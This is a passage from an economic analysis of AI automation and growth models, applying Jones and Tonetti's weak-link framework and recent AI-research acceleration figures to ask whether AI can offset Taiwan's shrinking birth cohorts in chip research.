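Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model around that objection. Producing anything requires many tasks, and a weak link is a task that is hard to automate and limits total output however well the other tasks go. Their equation for combining tasks is

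Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its importance, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The economists set σ at 0.3, which makes substitution difficult. If two tasks are equally important, doubling the output of one raises total output by only 25 percent, and making it infinite raises total output by only 35 percent.

People or machines can do each task, and companies switch to machines when they become cheaper. If machines took over tasks that make up a share s of all costs and did them without limit, output would rise by the factor

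(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Automating all software, which makes up 2 percent of the American economy, would raise output by just under 1 percent. Automating half of all paid work, which makes up a third of the economy, would raise it by about 19 percent. These gains depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19 percent from a later essay by Jones, but for automating half the economy, which implies a σ of 0.2.

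Jones and Tonetti set the model's other numbers by asking ChatGPT to list tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. The slow simulation applies the 3.6-point gap to the whole economy, and the fast one applies the 9.5-point gap. The table gives results from the March 2026 draft and from slides for a May talk (Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

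| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, March draft | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Growth, May slides | almost the same | 13% by 2040 |
| Income per person, March draft | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | 2.4 times its old trend in 2040 |
| Income per person, May slides | 15% above trend in 2060 | 3.2 times trend in 2040 |
| Eventual result in the March draft | very high growth after 2200 | infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

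A prediction of infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer apply. If some tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

The estimates are not robust. In February, Jones had presented a slow case in which income was 19 percent above trend in 2060. The economists call their measurement of automation "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The fast case also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, well above actual US growth since then.

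Both simulations assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year, which is already more than world population does. Long-run growth in the model is

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly each gain in output feeds back into more ideas and more automation. In the slow case Φ is 0.95, so growth climbs very slowly toward 19 percent a year. With a constant population it would fade instead, as it does in Besiroglu and colleagues' model. In the fast case Φ is 2.06, so growth accelerates even with a constant population. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, it would still accelerate as long as it started above 1.9 percent. Population decline thus ruins the slow case, which needs population growth most, and hardly affects the fast one.

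### Replies to the weak-link model

Several critics accept the logic of weak links but think AI will remove them sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks equally, although companies would have good reason to focus their research on the tasks that hold them back. The model also leaves out AI that speeds up AI research specifically, and digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. Coey admits that it is far easier to suggest these additions than to build a model that includes them.

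The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match human workers around 2030. Human labor would then no longer be the weak link, and σ would hardly matter. The argument depends on the robots, and the evidence from chip factories does not support such an early date, since Samsung set up its fab robotics team only in 2026.

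*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal reply. It models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, so better software can speed up hardware research and better hardware can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of research in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Weak links did not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough.

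*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts this result with Jones and Tonetti's, but the two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of tasks that people still do falls by 1.7 percent a year in the slow case and 4 percent in the fast one. Each 1 percent fall adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth in output per person, so 30 percent growth would require the share to fall by about 21 percent a year, halving about every three years. The dispute is therefore mostly about how fast the share will fall, which data on automation since 1950 cannot settle.

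Bazzichi and colleagues worry that if AI helps every company innovate faster, each invention will earn money for a shorter time before a rival replaces it, and companies may then prefer small, safe improvements. Chip research could suffer less from this than most fields, because TSMC has few rivals and its customers already pay for predictable improvements.

### The weak links in chip research

Research consists of many tasks, so the weak-link formula can show how much of it AI would have to do. The first column below assumes that researchers whose tasks AI takes over have nothing else useful to do. The second assumes that they move to the tasks AI cannot do, which changes the exponent from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). Both columns use a σ of 0.3 and assume that AI does its share for free.

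| Goal | Share of research AI must do if people cannot switch tasks | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| Make up for a 1% yearly fall in researchers for 20 years | 37% | 13% |
| Make up for the same fall for 75 years | 83% | 41% |
| Raise research effort by 7% a year for 20 years with a constant number of people | 96% | 62% |

Making up for missing researchers is much easier than maintaining the old pace of Moore's law. The table also shows how much depends on whether researchers can change jobs. Researchers who used to analyze defect data can learn to plan experiments, but they cannot make a furnace run faster.

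Chip research needs a lot of physical work. AI can read papers, simulate transistors, write analysis software and suggest which materials to try, but engineers must then test the ideas on real wafers. A wafer takes roughly three months to go through every step of an advanced process. Engineers can save time with short loops, which run only the steps under study and take days or weeks, but faults caused by interactions between many steps appear only in a full run. Testing reliability and building new machines are also slow. ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV lithography from a prototype into a production tool, partly because suppliers had to invent the mirrors and the light source.

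Suppose developing a new node takes 12 full experiments in a row, each with two weeks of planning and analysis and ten weeks in the fab (these numbers are invented). The project lasts 144 weeks. If AI does the planning and analysis instantly, the project still lasts 120 weeks, so progress is only 20 percent faster. If AI also predicts results so well that six experiments are enough, the project takes 60 weeks. AI would therefore help mostly by choosing better experiments.

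Running more experiments at once has limited benefits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can work on different useful tasks, because discovering the same thing twice adds little. In a fab, parallel experiments also use wafers and machine time that TSMC could otherwise sell to customers.

Jones writes in the abstract of his essay that people still have to decide what hypothesis to test, which is another possible weak link. It looks less permanent than the wafers, since AI has begun to propose its own experiments in some projects.

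### What AI researchers could do in late 2026

The best evidence comes from AI companies' own research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share the company's agents completed without help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The share of failures fell by 30 percent in those seven months, far faster than automation advances in either of Jones and Tonetti's cases. The comparison is loose because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

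Success varied widely by task. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases at monitoring training runs, but failed in 75 percent at writing the code that serves models to users, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day is $600,000 a year, forty times Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for an AI worker. (OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and a researcher may be running many agents at once.)

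Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, as the weak-link model would predict. But on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements. Both statements may be true if AI's help kept progress steady as the work got harder.

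In late November Britain's AI Security Institute described in its *Technical primer* how AI agents and people usually divide research work. Agents write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026. Everyone who worked on it now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless the world deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one lab, which is a narrow basis for such a large claim.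 OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

None of these results measures research on chip manufacturing. An AI that improves training software can test an idea within hours, so AI companies may automate their own research years before TSMC can automate process development.

### AI forecasts and birth cohorts on one timeline

| Year | AI forecast or simulation | People in Taiwan |
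|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI Futures Project: AI can probably replace the best AI researchers | Just over 200,000 turn 22 |
| 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | The small 2010 cohort turns 18 |
| 2030 | Bayesian Investor: robots match human workers at about this time | About 200,000 turn 22 |
| 2032 | | The 2010 cohort, about 166,000 births, turns 22 |
| 2037 | | The 2015 cohort, 213,598 births, turns 22 |
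| 2040 | Jones and Tonetti's fast case: growth of 10 to 13 percent | The 2018 cohort, 181,601 births, turns 22 |
| 2047 | | The 2025 cohort, 107,812 births, turns 22 |
| 2056 | | The 2025 cohort could finish doctorates at 31 |
| 2060 | Jones and Tonetti's slow case: income 13 to 15 percent above trend | The 2025 cohort turns 35 |

Even if the optimistic AI forecasts are fifteen years too early, the predicted systems would still arrive before Taiwan's smallest cohorts finish university. Those cohorts would affect research even later than fab work, because researchers start their careers later.

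### AI does most research by 2030, by 2045, or not this century

If AI does most chip research by about 2030, birth rates will hardly affect the number of researchers, because even someone who finishes a doctorate at 31 in that year was born in 1999. Chip progress would then depend on wafer experiments, computing power and the technicians who run the fabs, and Taiwan could still run short of those technicians in the 2040s.

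If the change comes in about 2045, population matters a little more. New researchers with doctorates that year will have been born in 2014, and those with master's degrees in about 2021, so most of the workforce will still come from the larger generations. If research effort shrinks by 1 percent a year for those two decades, transistor density in the earlier example that starts from the recent pace of 11 percent a year ends up 13 percent lower than it would with constant effort, a delay of roughly two years. Partial automation could prevent even that delay, because AI would need to do at most 37 percent of the research to make up for the missing people.

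Population becomes a major limit only if AI never does most research this century. After 75 years of the same 1 percent decline, density would be 47 times today's level instead of 131 times, assuming physics allows either. Chipmakers would then need many more researchers from India, China and other countries, and Jones's ceiling on knowledge would start to matter. But AI that did between 41 and 83 percent of the work would make up for the whole 75-year decline, so population would be decisive only if AI stalled below that level.

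That outcome looks unlikely. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of the short tasks they receive, and the failure rate is falling quickly. Choosing between 2030 and 2045 is much harder, and the need for wafer experiments is a good reason to expect chip research to be automated later than AI research. But either date leads to nearly the same conclusion about the supply of researchers.

### AI researchers need chips

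AI could replace missing chip researchers only if someone keeps making chips for it to run on. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a literature review, described a loop in which AI does all the work of making computers and so produces more of itself. It found no research that gave dates for such a loop. The loop could also run backward. A shortage of workers could reduce chip output, leaving fewer AI systems to do research and slowing the improvement of chips.

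Chip research would need only a modest share of the world's AI chips. At Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 each, 100,000 AI researchers would need $1.5 billion of hardware, about 0.3 percent of what Gartner expects AI data centers to spend on chips in 2026. If each one needed as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher uses, they would cost $60 billion a year. That is about a tenth of the chip spending Gartner expects, but less than the 20 largest chip companies spend on research. Chipmakers could outbid most other users for this computing because the results would be worth so much to them.

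A gradual loss of workers would reduce the number of AI researchers very slowly. If AI chips last five years and a labor shortage permanently cut production by 10 percent, the number of chips in use would take five years to fall by 10 percent. If better software also reduced the computing each AI researcher needs by 20 percent a year (an invented rate), the remaining chips could run 2.7 times as many AI researchers after those five years as before.

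Better chips can also feed back into research. If AI does all chip research and fabs make a constant number of wafers, research effort grows in proportion to transistor density. The growth rate of density is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates as long as λ is larger than β. If fabs make η percent fewer wafers each year, density must also be growing faster than

η / (1 − β/λ)

In Bloom and colleagues' data β/λ is about 0.2, so with 1 percent fewer wafers a year, density would have to grow by only 1.25 percent a year. But chip research has probably become much harder since. If effort at TSMC and the equipment makers still grows by 10.5 percent a year, as in Nintil's count for 1995 to 2015, and density grows by 11 percent, then β/λ is about 0.95. Density would have to grow by more than 20 percent a year, almost twice its recent pace, so progress would gradually slow. (The formula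 leaves out better software and better chip design, which could keep the loop going without denser transistors.)

Even after AI has taken over the research, a shortage of fab workers would limit how many AI researchers the world could run.

Chipmakers could also create a shortage of researchers by trusting the early forecasts too much. If a company stopped hiring junior researchers in 2027 because it expected AI to replace them by 2030, but the AI didn't arrive until 2045, the company would enter the 2040s with hardly any researchers who had ten or fifteen years of experience. It would also have missed its chance to recruit from Taiwan's large 2014 to 2016 cohorts.
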